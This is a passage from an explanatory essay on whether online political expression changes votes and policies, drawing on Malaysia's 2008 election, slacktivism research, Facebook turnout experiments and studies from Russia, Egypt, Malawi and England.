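### A survey that found no effect

Three researchers at Universiti Teknologi MARA, a Malaysian public university, surveyed 1,100 people in four regions over a month and came to a very different conclusion. About 80% had heard of blogs, but the researchers found "no concrete evidence" that regular blog readers leaned towards the opposition, the newspaper The Star reported. Many people who relied on newspapers and television had switched to the opposition too. According to Bernama's *Study* (2008), a report by the national news agency, banners, posters and pamphlets had swayed voters instead.

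Bernama's report on the survey gives no figures for how blog readers and other people voted, so it's unclear how large a difference the researchers could have missed. Voters may also have been wary of telling a stranger they had voted against the government. The lead researcher, Baharuddin Aziz, himself seemed to think blogs could hurt BN. He told Bernama that bloggers' impact had been insignificant in two earlier by-elections, "unlike what happened during the 2008 general election", and that the public had turned to blogs because the government failed to explain itself.

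Between 2004 and 2008, the share of Malaysians online rose from about 40% to 60%. If the internet reduced BN's vote share by 6.6 points, and only by influencing these newly connected people, then roughly a third of them must have switched from BN to the opposition because of what they saw online. That would be a very large effect for any medium, and a survey of 1,100 people should have detected some sign of it.

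There must be another explanation. People who were already online in 2004 may have started reading more politics, which would spread the effect over a larger group. Miner's estimate may be too high. Or the news may have passed from people who were online to neighbours who weren't. In that case, a blog reader and a newspaper reader in the same town would vote alike, and the survey would show no difference between them even if the blog had influenced both.

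### How online news reached people who were offline

There are many stories of people passing printed web pages to those without an internet connection. The practice went back to Reformasi, when supporters photocopied and faxed them. A politician told Tang that by 2008 the regulars at a village coffee shop would include at least one person with internet access, who read everything and printed it out for the rest. Wong's *Kingmaker Web 2.0* also describes mass distribution of printouts in rural areas, and says that Chinese-language newspapers, which were a little freer than the others, picked up stories from the web.

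Malaysiakini's videos also circulated on discs. Hindraf, a new movement for the rights of Malaysian Indians, toured rural Indian communities showing *Hard Questions, No Answers*, a Malaysiakini film about demolished temples and evicted squatters. Malaysiakini's chief executive, Premesh Chandran, told Wong that strangers cheered his camera crews at rallies in remote places, and he attributed this almost entirely to the discs. He said the government had assumed that online news would reach only people who were online, and "they didn't consider the spillover effect".

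Such methods were needed. Chinnasamy and Griffiths cite official internet access rates of 85.3% in cities and 14.7% in the countryside, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are more likely to be shares of all users. On either interpretation, most villagers who learned of something published only online must have got it from someone else.

Nobody seems to have counted the printouts or asked a sample of villagers whether they had read one, so it is unclear how many did. Chandran had a business reason to think his discs were popular. The survey's finding about pamphlets is suggestive, because some of them contained material from Malaysiakini, but most were probably ordinary party leaflets.

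This copying also complicates Miner's estimate. The estimate reasonably includes the effect of printouts that stayed within a district, but printouts that went to poorly connected districts made those districts vote more like well-connected ones, which shrank the difference he was measuring. If a lot of material travelled that far, the internet's total influence was larger than he found.

### Crowds, parties and blogging candidates

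Three marches in late 2007 gave the websites much of their material. In September, about 2,000 lawyers and supporters marched in Putrajaya, the administrative capital, over alleged fixing of judges' appointments. A video about the same scandal drew millions of views on YouTube. On 10 November, about 40,000 people joined a rally in Kuala Lumpur by Bersih, a coalition for clean elections. Hindraf's rally two weeks later drew about 30,000 by Khoo's estimate, though other estimates range from 5,000 to 50,000. Police used tear gas and water cannon at both rallies. The mainstream media focused on damage and lost trade, while Malaysiakini and blogs published hundreds of pictures of choking protesters.

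Khoo argues that opposition websites became effective in 2008 because they were joined to what he calls physical coalitions, meaning the Bar Council, Bersih, Hindraf and the opposition parties, linked by Anwar, who had been free since 2004. The websites let people who disliked the government for different reasons think of themselves as one community. A Malay supporter of the Islamist party in the north-east, for example, could look at the site of a mainly Chinese party without having to visit its office. Websites had done this since 1998, but that had not been enough to win an election. In 2008 BN lost Malay, Chinese and Indian votes together, whereas it had usually lost Malay votes in one election and Chinese or Indian votes in another.

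Oon Yeoh, an early Malaysian blogger, was even more sceptical about the effect of online media. He told Wong that the desire for change had been vague, and barely affected by videos about judge-fixing, until mass rallies in the last days of the campaign "hammered home the need for change". This is one man's impression, but as a blogger he had little reason to understate the influence of blogs.

Some bloggers became politicians. Hah counts at least 20 members of the new parliament who kept a blog at the time. The best known was Jeff Ooi, who posted his bank details and raised more than 100,000 ringgit, about US$32,000, from his readers. These bloggers had made their names online and then won seats through ordinary parties. But most of the ten blogging candidates Hah interviewed said blogs were not a major platform during the 13-day official campaign. They used their blogs before the campaign,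 to become known, and again after polling day.

The blogs were also less spontaneous than they looked. Hah describes a group of bloggers who called themselves a "band of brotherhood" and met in secret to decide which national leaders to attack. They then flooded the blogs with damaging stories, which one member described as "psychological warfare". Hah suspects from the bloggers' political connections that former media and political insiders were using the campaign, and sees it as a reflection of feuds inside UMNO.

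### Which reading fits

The weak reading holds here, as it does in almost any election. The middle reading, in which online content has to spread through talk, print or meetings, fits Malaysia better than most places because so many voters could not have seen the content any other way. It is also the simplest way to reconcile Miner with the survey. But the evidence for it is largely anecdotal, and in the cities, where BN lost 10 of the 11 seats in Kuala Lumpur, plenty of voters could read Malaysiakini directly. Neither study compared people who only read it with people who also talked about it.

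The evidence fits the strong reading somewhat less well. All three marches took place in or near the capital, and news of them could reach the whole country, yet districts where internet access had grown faster still swung further. Online news apparently affected voters even without a march in their own town. Its effect may still have depended on marches happening somewhere, since the websites would otherwise have had much less to show.

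### How the ruling parties responded

UMNO, BN's main party, already had a unit of "cyber-troopers" in 2004. By its own account, it kept pace with the opposition online that year but then failed to notice that pictures and videos had overtaken written posts. The OpenNet Initiative, which tracks internet censorship, repeats a report that the opposition had more than 7,500 websites and blogs in 2008, while BN had three. The gap alarmed UMNO, although it is weak evidence of how many people read the sites.

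Najib Razak, who replaced Abdullah in 2009, started a personal website and joined Facebook and Twitter. UMNO's youth wing created a New Media Unit, and one of its first jobs was to increase the number of friendly bloggers. The authorities also still used older methods, holding Raja Petra without trial for part of 2008. Unknown parties crippled Malaysiakini with cyber-attacks just before a state election in 2011. The opposition lost the state of Perak when three of its assembly members defected. Khoo blames the opposition's lack of lasting ties to unions, community groups and local associations, ties that websites and rallies had not built.

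Scholars writing in these years doubted that the internet had remade Malaysian politics. Weiss's report *Politics in Cyberspace* (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, 2012) found little reason to expect new forms of online mobilisation to produce different results, but found that young people in cities were becoming more political. *The New Media and Malaysian Politics in Historical Perspective* (2013) compares new media to earlier waves of modernisation, which changed politicians' strategies without changing the basis of BN's rule.

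Najib said the 2013 election would be a "social media election". By then he had a million followers on Twitter and 1.2 million likes on Facebook, reportedly more than Anwar. Each side accused the other of paying bloggers, and UMNO leaders confirmed to Hah that this happened. BN stayed in power, but with seven fewer seats than in 2008.

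## Does cheap online expression lead people to act, or does it replace action?

Nobody knows how many of the people who liked Najib Razak's Facebook page went on to vote for his coalition, or whether clicking made them more likely to. Optimists think a click is a first step towards voting, giving money or marching, while Evgeny Morozov's criticism of "slacktivism" is that clicking replaces these actions. Election results can't settle this because they don't show what individuals did after clicking.

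### Active online, active offline

Surveys mostly find that people who are more active online are also more active offline. Shelley Boulianne, a sociologist at MacEwan University, has combined the results of many of these surveys in meta-analyses. *Social media use and participation* (2015) covers 36 studies containing 170 estimates, since one survey may yield one figure for voting and another for protest. About 82% of the estimates were positive, meaning that people who used social media more also took part more in politics or community life. Only 49% were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a link less than one time in 20.

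These percentages show how often the studies found a link, not how strong it was. The studies' statistical methods differed too much for Boulianne to put all the results on one scale. Her best evidence on street protest comes from Chile, where Valenzuela used a survey taken during the mass protests of 2011 and found that social media users were 11 times more likely to march than non-users. The evidence for a link with election campaigning was much weaker, with 68% of the estimates positive and only 27% statistically significant. Boulianne also found little sign that the much-praised social media work of Barack Obama's campaigns had made people more likely to vote or volunteer.

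Critics often accuse young people of slacktivism. Boulianne and Theocharis (2018), in *Young people, digital media and engagement*, pooled more than 100 studies of people aged 13 to 34, with 942 estimates from about 85,000 respondents. More than 80% of the estimates showed a positive link between digital media use and engagement. If clicking replaced action, we would expect heavier users to do less offline, but fewer than 3% of the estimates were significantly negative.

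Boulianne and Theocharis found no relationship between the hours young people spent online and their offline participation, but liking political posts and signing online petitions were strongly correlated with offline acts such as joining a boycott. Hours online include games, shopping and videos, so they hardly distinguish activists from other people. Liking a political post is already a small political act, so it and boycotting both largely reflect political interest. The strongest correlations are therefore little help in working out what causes what.

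*How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation* (Oser, 2022) found that political efficacy, the belief that one can understand and influence politics, is as strongly associated with online participation as with offline participation. This makes it hard to dismiss online participants as unserious.

### Which comes first?

A woman who follows politics closely might sign petitions online, vote in every election and occasionally march, while her neighbour, who ignores politics, does none of these things. A survey of the two would find a perfect correlation between signing petitions and marching, even if the woman would still march without internet access.

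Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, can better test whether online activity leads to offline activity or the reverse. If online activity leads to offline activity, people who posted a lot in January should have become more active offline by July than people who were equally active offline in January but posted little. If the influence runs the other way, people who marched in January should be posting more by July.

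The link looks much weaker in panel studies than in one-off surveys. Only six of the studies in Boulianne's 2015 collection used panels, and they produced 23 estimates. Of these, 13 (57%) were positive, when chance alone would give 11 or 12. In one-off surveys, 86% were positive. There may still be a link, because 26% of the panel estimates were significant and chance would produce about 5%.

Five years later, Oser and Boulianne (2020) had many more panels to work with. *Reinforcement effects between digital media use and political participation* combined 279 estimates from 38 panels and found more support for the reverse direction, in which people who are already politically active take up digital media. The relationship was stronger in studies that left more than six months between surveys, although researchers usually expect political effects to fade. In *Using digital media reinforces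 inequalities in political participation* (2020), a summary for the London School of Economics, they warn that the growth of digital media could widen the gap between people who take part in politics and people who don't.

ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, argues from surveys and case studies that online and offline activism reinforce each other among young people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. Panel surveys may miss short-lived effects. A text message that brings 200 people to a palace, as one did in Kuwait, has its effect within days, and a survey repeated six months later could easily fail to detect it.

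Even panel studies can't fully rule out slacktivism. Suppose a committed activist signs ten petitions and goes on four marches, but would have gone on five without the petitions. She still does more of both than her neighbour, so in a one-off survey she counts as evidence against slacktivism. A panel might reveal the missing march, but only if nothing else in her life changed between the two interviews. The surest way to detect such an effect is to choose at random who makes the small gesture, then compare what the two groups do afterwards.

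### Gestures in public and in private

The marketing researchers Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza published a set of such experiments in 2014. They distinguished token support, such as wearing a ribbon or joining a Facebook group, from meaningful support, which requires money or time. In one experiment, they offered people at a Canadian university a free poppy, the emblem people wear to honour war veterans. Some wore the poppy where others could see it, some took it away in an envelope, and a third group got no poppy. They then asked everyone for a donation. People who had the poppy in an envelope gave more than people who wore it. In other experiments, people signed a petition or joined a Facebook group, and again they helped more after doing so privately than publicly.

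Kristofferson and his colleagues explain this with two motives for helping. People want to look good to others, and they want to act consistently with their own values. Wearing a visible poppy satisfies the first motive straight away, while keeping one hidden reminds people of their values and makes them readier to act on them. The difference between the visible and hidden groups was smaller among people who already felt close to the cause.

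In the poppy experiment, people who wore the poppy gave less than people who hid it, but no less than people who had no poppy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that public gestures make people less generous than they would otherwise be. The public gesture was a missed opportunity for the charity, which is a milder problem than the one Morozov described.

Three smaller experiments, with 76, 59 and 48 participants, came closer to showing that online expression replaces action. After a low-effort online act on behalf of a group, people were less willing to join a demonstration or a panel discussion. But experiments of that size can't measure an effect precisely, and these measured willingness to take part rather than actual attendance. In another test, with 143 people, the effect of sharing a campaign depended on how active participants had been before and on whether they believed sharing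 made a difference.

Most political gestures on social media are public by design, so the poppy result should worry campaigners who hope that people who change their profile picture will go on to donate. The problem also exists offline. Moussaoui (2022) applies the word slacktivism to wearing a badge, which people did long before Facebook, as well as to liking a post.

### One message to 61 million people

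*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a far larger experiment, which tested whether an online message could get people to vote. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, the researchers randomly divided all adult American users who visited Facebook into three groups. About 60 million people saw a box at the top of their news feed that urged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, showed how many users had reported voting, and offered an "I Voted" button. The box also showed photographs of up to six friends who had clicked the button. A second group of about 611,000 saw the same box without the photographs, and a third of about 613,000 saw no box.

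The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to see who had actually voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the box with their friends' faces than among people who saw no box. The box without faces had no detectable effect. Even with so many users, the margins of error are wide. The true effect of the box with faces could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.7 points, and the box without faces could have raised or lowered turnout by half a point undetected.

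Clicks overstated the effect on voting. Adding the faces raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%, an increase about five times as large as the increase in actual voting. Most of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have voted anyway or who hadn't voted.

Bond and colleagues then looked at the friends of the people in each group. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, and the researchers counted about ten of them as close, based on how often they interacted with the user on the site. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a user was about 0.22 points more likely to vote. The other 139 friends had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

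For voting, this experiment largely supports Malcolm Gladwell's argument about strong ties, though he would not have predicted that a message on a website would activate them. Bond and colleagues also think that some of the influence probably passed between friends face to face, where Facebook could not observe it. If so, the experiment supports the middle reading of the claim about moving offline, in which online content has its effect through conversation.

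The 280,000 indirect votes are the less certain part of the estimate. The effect per close friend was 0.224 points, only slightly above 0.174, the most that chance alone would usually produce. The statistician Andrew Gelman warned, in National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*, that researchers who look for small effects can find all sorts of things that might not replicate. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference talk on the 2010 trial and a second one in 2012, offers some reassurance because it again identified strong ties as the ones that mattered.

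Facebook urged everyone to vote, whichever party they favoured, so many of the 340,000 extra votes would have cancelled each other out. Far fewer votes can decide a close election, as in 2000, when George Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537. But to change a result, a message like this has to reach one side's supporters more than the other's. A campaign would also need a way to get its message to those people, whereas Facebook could put a box at the top of everyone's page.

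### A million members and $90,776

Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, checked Gladwell's Save Darfur example against complete records of one Save Darfur group on Causes, a Facebook application that let members donate and invite others to join. In January 2010 the group had 1,174,612 members, who had given a total of $90,776 over 989 days, an average of just under eight cents each.

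Lewis and colleagues examined only members who had been in the group for at least 300 days, so that recent members who had had little time to act would not skew the results. Of these, 99.76% had never donated through the group and 72.19% had never recruited anyone. Activity was concentrated among a few members, one of whom recruited 1,196 others. When the researchers removed from the data the most influential 1% of members and everyone recruited directly or indirectly through them, the group lost almost 63% of its membership and 47% of the money it had raised.

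The odds of donating were about three and a half times as high for people who had found the group by themselves as for people who had joined because a friend invited them. Among those who were invited, the odds were about seven times as high if the person who invited them was also a donor. People recruited by members who sent out invitations in bulk did slightly less than other recruits.

The researchers doubt that the low donation rate simply reflects people's reluctance to give to distant causes. Appeals by post typically get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, against 0.24% of the Facebook group's members, and the Save Darfur Coalition raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 financial year alone. The comparison is imperfect, since charities choose whom to write to and pay for postage, while joining the group was free. But it is enough to show that the group was a weak fundraising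 tool.

This study suggests that most people who click do nothing more, but it is weaker evidence that clicking stops them from acting. Lewis and colleagues had no comparison group of similar people who never joined, and a member who gave nothing might have given nothing anyway. They also could not see whether members marched, wrote to politicians or donated by post. They do suggest that the group could have discouraged giving by showing its membership count on the front page, since someone who sees a million other supporters may feel that her own $20 isn't needed.

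### Who sees political posts?

Another complaint about online politics is that people mostly address those who already agree with them. Political posting is certainly concentrated, and the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets mentioning national politics. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) describes the same pattern of a small, active group and a silent majority, and investigates its causes. The researchers recruited 520 Americans, assigned them to six private Reddit communities, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. They tested whether social norms or incentives could draw the silent members in, and warned that when a few people do most of the talking, everyone else gets a distorted idea of public opinion.

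Many more people read political posts than write them, but the selection they see leans their way. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, using Facebook data on American adults in 2020, reported in 2023 that most of what people saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Only a small part of it was political information or news. Around the presidential election, the researchers cut the amount of like-minded material in the feeds of some of 23,377 volunteers by about a third. This had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, which is roughly what one would expect if the material had mostly matched what they already thought.

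However, online political content also reaches people who aren't already committed. Boulianne cites Pew research from the early 2010s in which about half of Facebook users got news there, and a large majority of them came across it while looking at something else. People who care little about politics rarely seek out a party's page, but they may see political posts a cousin shares.

World Economic Forum's *Does 'slacktivism' have any real impact?* (2015) reports on a study of protest messages on Twitter led by Pablo Barberá and Sandra González-Bailón, who found that online engagement helps a protest grow into a movement and last longer. In their data, the many users who each contributed little were together about as important for spreading the messages as the committed few. A slacktivist who shares one post and does nothing else may still show it to someone who will march.

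Sharing a petition, though, is different from signing it, even when signing takes one more click. According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, outrage helped posts about petitions spread on X but did not always bring signatures. The researchers only observed what people did, so something other than outrage may explain the pattern.

### What a converted audience is good for

A one-sided audience will usually contain far more people to mobilise than to persuade. Suppose a party's page reaches 100,000 people, of whom 95,000 already support the party. The page can persuade at most the other 5,000. If it wins over 2% of them, and they would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the party gains 100 votes and the opponent loses 100, which changes the margin by 200. If 70% of the 95,000 supporters would vote anyway, 28,500 would stay at home, and getting 2% of those to the polls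 would change the margin by 570. The percentages are invented, and in practice persuading and mobilising may not be equally hard. A 2026 study found that conversations with AI chatbots mobilised people who already supported a cause, so they may be useful in the same way.

The numbers are even more favourable for a protest, because it doesn't need a majority, as the Kuwaiti campaign showed. But the panel studies suggest that the supporters who follow politics most closely online would often have turned up anyway. The people worth reaching are those who agree but don't usually act, and they are harder to find on a party's page. The 2010 Facebook message had an advantage because it reached everyone who opened the site that day, including people who never looked at anything political.

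### How much of the slacktivism charge survives?

Morozov was right about how little most people do after a click. He was also partly right about the psychology, since a public gesture seems to lead to less further help than a private one, at least among people with no strong attachment to the cause. But the direct evidence for his central claim, that easy gestures replace harder ones, is a handful of small experiments that mostly measured what people said they would do. If replacement were common and large, some surveys should have found that people who click more do less offline, but almost none have.

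The more practical danger is that organisers may mistake the number of supporters for a measure of commitment. At the donation rate observed in the Save Darfur group, a campaign would need more than four million members to get 10,000 donors.

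## Can online voice change outcomes without a visible movement offline?

Ministers, like campaigners, can see how little effort most clicks take. A minister who receives a petition with a million names can guess that nearly all the signers will do nothing more, as Lewis and colleagues found for Save Darfur. If ministers think this way, online voice should fail at the last of the four steps, when an institution decides whether to respond, unless a crowd backs it up. This is the strong reading, in which nothing changes until people visibly act together. The hardest test of it is whether votes or policies have changed when nobody marched.

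### Why a crowd is better evidence than a petition

Clay Shirky took his idea of the information cascade from Susanne Lohmann's work on the Leipzig demonstrations. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) explains why a leader might change a policy because of a protest even when the protesters can't force the change. The leader doesn't know how badly the policy is working, but each citizen knows a little from experience. Marching takes an afternoon, and one extra marcher makes hardly any difference, so moderates march only if the policy has hurt them enough to make it worth the trouble. Some extremists march whatever their experience, because they want the policy gone. The leader therefore estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes the policy if enough moderates are left.

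Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mayor introduces a new tax in a city with 100,000 moderates. The tax hurts 1% of them badly enough to march if it is working, and 5% if it is failing. Another 2,000 people march against every tax. The mayor should expect 3,000 marchers if the tax is working and 7,000 if it is failing, and might sensibly back down if more than 5,000 come. If 10,000 people marched against every tax instead, a crowd of 11,000 would be no reason to back down, since that many would march even if the tax were working.

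If the march were an online petition instead, people who find the tax mildly annoying would sign too, because signing takes seconds. There might be 30,000 of them, give or take 10,000 depending on who happens to share the link. The mayor should then expect about 33,000 signatures if the tax is working and 37,000 if it is failing. Random variation easily hides a difference of 4,000, so the mayor would learn almost nothing from the petition, even though far more people would sign it than would have marched.

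The discounting of extremists matters in practice. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that in countries where an elected government is attacking democracy, even large crowds don't necessarily mean a movement is succeeding, particularly if people turn out along party lines. A president likewise learns little from a protest attended only by the other party's voters.

Protests can reveal a great deal, though. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann argues that 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 made public what many East Germans already knew privately about their regime. Protests can also mislead. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, Lohmann (1994) shows that protests before a vote may add so much noise that voters would have chosen better without them.

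### Crowds are getting cheaper too

All this assumes that a crowd is hard to produce. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who has joined or studied protests from southern Mexico to Istanbul, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that it has become much easier. She thinks governments care about a march mainly because of what else the marchers might do, such as vote a politician out or bring a city to a halt. She compares a march to the leap a grazing gazelle sometimes makes straight up in the air. The leap makes the gazelle easier to spot, but only a strong one can jump that high, so a lion does better to chase another. If gazelles could fix springs to their hooves, a high jump would no longer show that they were strong.

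Digital tools can shorten the preparation for a protest. Before the internet, activists might spend six months preparing one rally. The work was tedious, but it taught them to make decisions together and left them with an organisation after the rally. The 1963 March on Washington may have been the peak of the civil-rights movement, whereas the occupation of a New York park in 2011 was arguably the start of Occupy. Two crowds of the same size can therefore have very different prospects. Tufekci found that many of the newer movements could not change tactics after their first big success, which she calls "tactical freeze". In 2013 she was among protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park who had organised communal kitchens, libraries and clinics but rejected formal politics.

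The youth protests of 2024 and 2025 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) write in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that leaderless movements mobilise fast and are hard to repress completely, but may struggle to restrain their own violent fringe or make promises a government would believe. In Nepal, peaceful marchers lost control of the protests within a day, and a crowd burned down the parliament building. The protesters brought down the government, then used Discord, a chat service, to choose an interim one. In Madagascar, the protests ended in a military coup.

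Crowds can still work. Chenoweth and Cebul report that between 1990 and 2020, nonviolent campaigns to topple a government or win independence succeeded 56% of the time when young people made up more than half of the front line, and 40% of the time when they made up less than a tenth. But a government that has seen a few of these movements collapse might reasonably wait to see whether the next one does too.

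Tufekci also argues that online acts can be risky. The Chinese artist Ai Weiwei risked more by tweeting against his government than she did by joining antiwar marches in the United States. Clicks can also make a small crowd more alarming to a government. About 150 people protested against the police in Cairo on 25 January 2010, and a few thousand came on the same date in 2011, still a small crowd for a city of seven million. But by then hundreds of thousands of Egyptians had clicked "yes" on a Facebook invitation to the protest, and Tunisians had just overthrown their president, so the Egyptian authorities had good reason to think that many more people might follow.

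Her book also describes a case that comes close to online voice changing an outcome without a crowd offline. In June 2015, ten days after a racist gunman killed nine people in a Black church in South Carolina, the activist Bree Newsome climbed the flagpole at the state house and took down the Confederate flag. Pictures of her spread online immediately, and within days the legislature voted to remove the flag permanently. But legislators were already debating the flag, and the murders had made it hard to defend, so Newsome and the people who shared her picture may only have sped up its removal.

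### Tweets and crowds in Russia and Egypt

The best evidence that social media lead people to protest comes from Russia, where protests broke out across the country after fraud in the parliamentary election of December 2011. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) tested whether VK, Russia's most popular social network, had made protests more likely. They studied 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend. Simply comparing cities couldn't show this, because a city with many young graduates might have more VK users and more protesters even if VK had no effect.

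The researchers got around this problem by using VK's early history. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first he approved every account himself. The earliest users were mostly fellow students, and their friends and relatives at home tended to join next. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there still had more VK users in 2011, but sending more students several years earlier or later made no such difference. Like the distance to the cables in Malaysia, this gave the researchers differences in internet use that probably had nothing to do with politics.

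"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimated that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The same method showed no significant effect on protests before VK existed, including those of the late Soviet period, although some of these estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence that the method is sound.

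VK could have increased protest by turning people against the government or by helping people who already opposed it to coordinate. The evidence favours coordination. Weeks before the election, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say that they might protest. Among large cities, those whose users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook had less protest, although people discussed the fraud on both networks. This fits coordination, because people can get news on either network but need to be on the same one as their friends to arrange to meet at a march.

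One weakness of this argument is that the fraud became news only after the survey. Opinion could have changed within days, and VK could have contributed. Enikolopov and colleagues doubt this, partly because the protesters' complaints went well beyond the fraud. Their study supports Shirky's view that easy messaging helps people act together, but it measures only protest and not its effects. The marches didn't reverse the election result, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again the following March.

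*The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2018) compares the effects of tweets and crowds more directly, using share prices to measure how seriously investors took Egypt's 2011 uprising. Some companies profited from close links to President Hosni Mubarak's party, so their shares should have fallen when investors thought those links were losing value. According to MIT News' *Street signs*, a crowd of 500,000 in Tahrir Square lowered the value of these companies by 0.8% compared with others. In the 311 million tweets the researchers examined, protest hashtags predicted large demonstrations, but tweets alone had no direct effect on share prices. Daron Acemoglu said that "you can scream and shout whatever you want on social media" without directly changing anything, though it might bring change if people use it to organise.

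This is about as close as anyone has come to directly testing the strong reading, and the result supports it. But share prices reflect only what investors expect, and these investors were badly wrong. Acemoglu pointed out that with perfect foresight they would have sold shares in the ruling party's companies and bought shares in the army's. Daily prices also can't capture slower effects, such as more Egyptians becoming ready to march after years of blogging about police torture.

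A call to action on social media doesn't reliably produce a crowd. Faris (2010), in *Revolutions Without Revolutionaries?*, compared two nearly identical strikes that Egypt's April 6th Youth Movement called for 6 April 2008 and 6 April 2009. In 2008, textile workers in the city of Mahalla had planned their own strike for that day, and riots broke out there. The 2009 strike failed. Faris concluded that online networks can't replace the difficult work of grassroots organising.

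### Votes that changed without a march

Lohmann's mayor needs a crowd because she has to guess what people think. In an election, officials count the votes, and a voter who changed her mind privately counts as much as one who marched. So there is little reason to expect the strong reading to hold for elections, and it mostly doesn't.

The VK study contains a counterexample, because the government's candidates did better in cities with more VK users. This was already true in the 2008 presidential election, so the 2011 protests can't be the cause. The estimates imply that 10% more users added about two percentage points to the 2011 vote share of United Russia, the ruling party, though the true figure could plausibly be less than half a point or more than ten. Fraud probably distorted the official results, but an opinion poll taken just before the vote showed the same pattern. Enikolopov and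 colleagues suggest that VK may have carried more content favourable to the government than to the opposition.

Elsewhere the internet has more often hurt governments. A 2021 study by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya covered about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. It found that approval of the government fell on average as 3G mobile internet reached a region. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government censored newspapers and television, which is consistent with Miner's findings in Malaysia. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes to populist parties, while other opposition parties gained nothing. People who hear bad news about a government online may stop trusting the other established parties as well.

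*Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies* (Yeandle, 2025) compared polling stations in Malawi that gained 3G coverage between the 2014 and 2019 elections with stations that still had none. The ruling party's vote share fell by four to five percentage points more at the stations that gained coverage. Turnout didn't rise there, so the shift probably came from voters changing sides, although different people could have voted in each election. Villagers told Yeandle that coverage "was just there one day", and it had not gone mainly to places where the government was already unpopular.

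Few Malawian villagers had smartphones, so most can't have seen the opposition's posts directly. Party activists used WhatsApp to reach chiefs and other community leaders, who told the party what local people needed and, as one activist put it, "helped us get people to come to rallies". Because those rallies may have mattered, Malawi is weak evidence against the strong reading. It is good evidence for the middle reading, in which online content works through offline talk and meetings. A ruling-party strategist told Yeandle that anyone who depends on social media is finished once somebody shuts it down.

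The effect was too small to decide the election. Voters cast almost 150,000 votes at the newly covered stations, and 5% of that is about 7,500, while the official margin was about 159,000. Judges later annulled the election over irregularities, and the president stayed in office until the opposition won the re-run.

Broadband seems to have lowered turnout in English local elections. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, studied council elections from 2006 to 2010. They used rainfall to isolate the effect of broadband, since rain damages the network and makes connections more expensive to provide. Each one-point rise in the percentage of households with broadband lowered turnout by about 0.21 percentage points. The fall was steepest in wards with more young and less educated people. The parties' vote shares didn't change, though incumbents seem to have benefited.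 Rain had no clear effect on turnout before broadband arrived, which suggests that the results weren't just due to voters avoiding wet weather.

The figure is hard to apply to the whole rise in broadband. Between 2003 and 2011 the share of households with broadband rose from 6% to 74%. If each percentage point had cut turnout by 0.21 points, that rise would have cut it by about 14 points. Turnout in English council elections didn't fall that much, so either something else pushed it up or the effect shrank as broadband spread. The effect may well have shrunk. Gavazza and colleagues cite research on Italy in which broadband lowered turnout at first but later encouraged other kinds of political participation, online and offline.

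Gavazza and colleagues attribute the fall in British turnout to people with broadband reading fewer local newspapers and listening to less radio, while many of them used the internet for entertainment rather than local news. They also found signs that policy changed as a result. Council spending fell by at least 0.26% for each extra percentage point of broadband take-up, and the cuts seemed to fall hardest on social housing and social services, which matter most to the people who had stopped voting. They say this evidence is weaker than their evidence on turnout. If it is right, the internet changed policy without any movement, because some people stopped voting and councillors responded.

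Twitter's spread in the United States, like VK's, depended partly on a historical accident. Twitter took off at a festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties that were home to more of the people who joined around then still had more users years later. Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used this to estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016, though he still won. They found a similar effect in 2020, but little effect on congressional elections. They think Twitter's mostly liberal content persuaded some moderates to vote against Trump.

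These studies show that votes can change without a march, but they are weaker evidence about online voice because most measure internet access. A new 3G mast brings political posts, but also football scores, job adverts and family messages. Only the Russian and American studies isolate the effect of a social network, and neither can show which posts mattered. The results don't fit any simple rule about who benefits. Governments lost votes in Malaysia and Malawi and gained them in Russia, while in England no party gained.

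### Six weeks without Facebook

Researchers can separate the effects of social media from those of the rest of the internet by paying people to give it up. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, recruited about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. They randomly assigned some to stay off for six weeks and the others for one.

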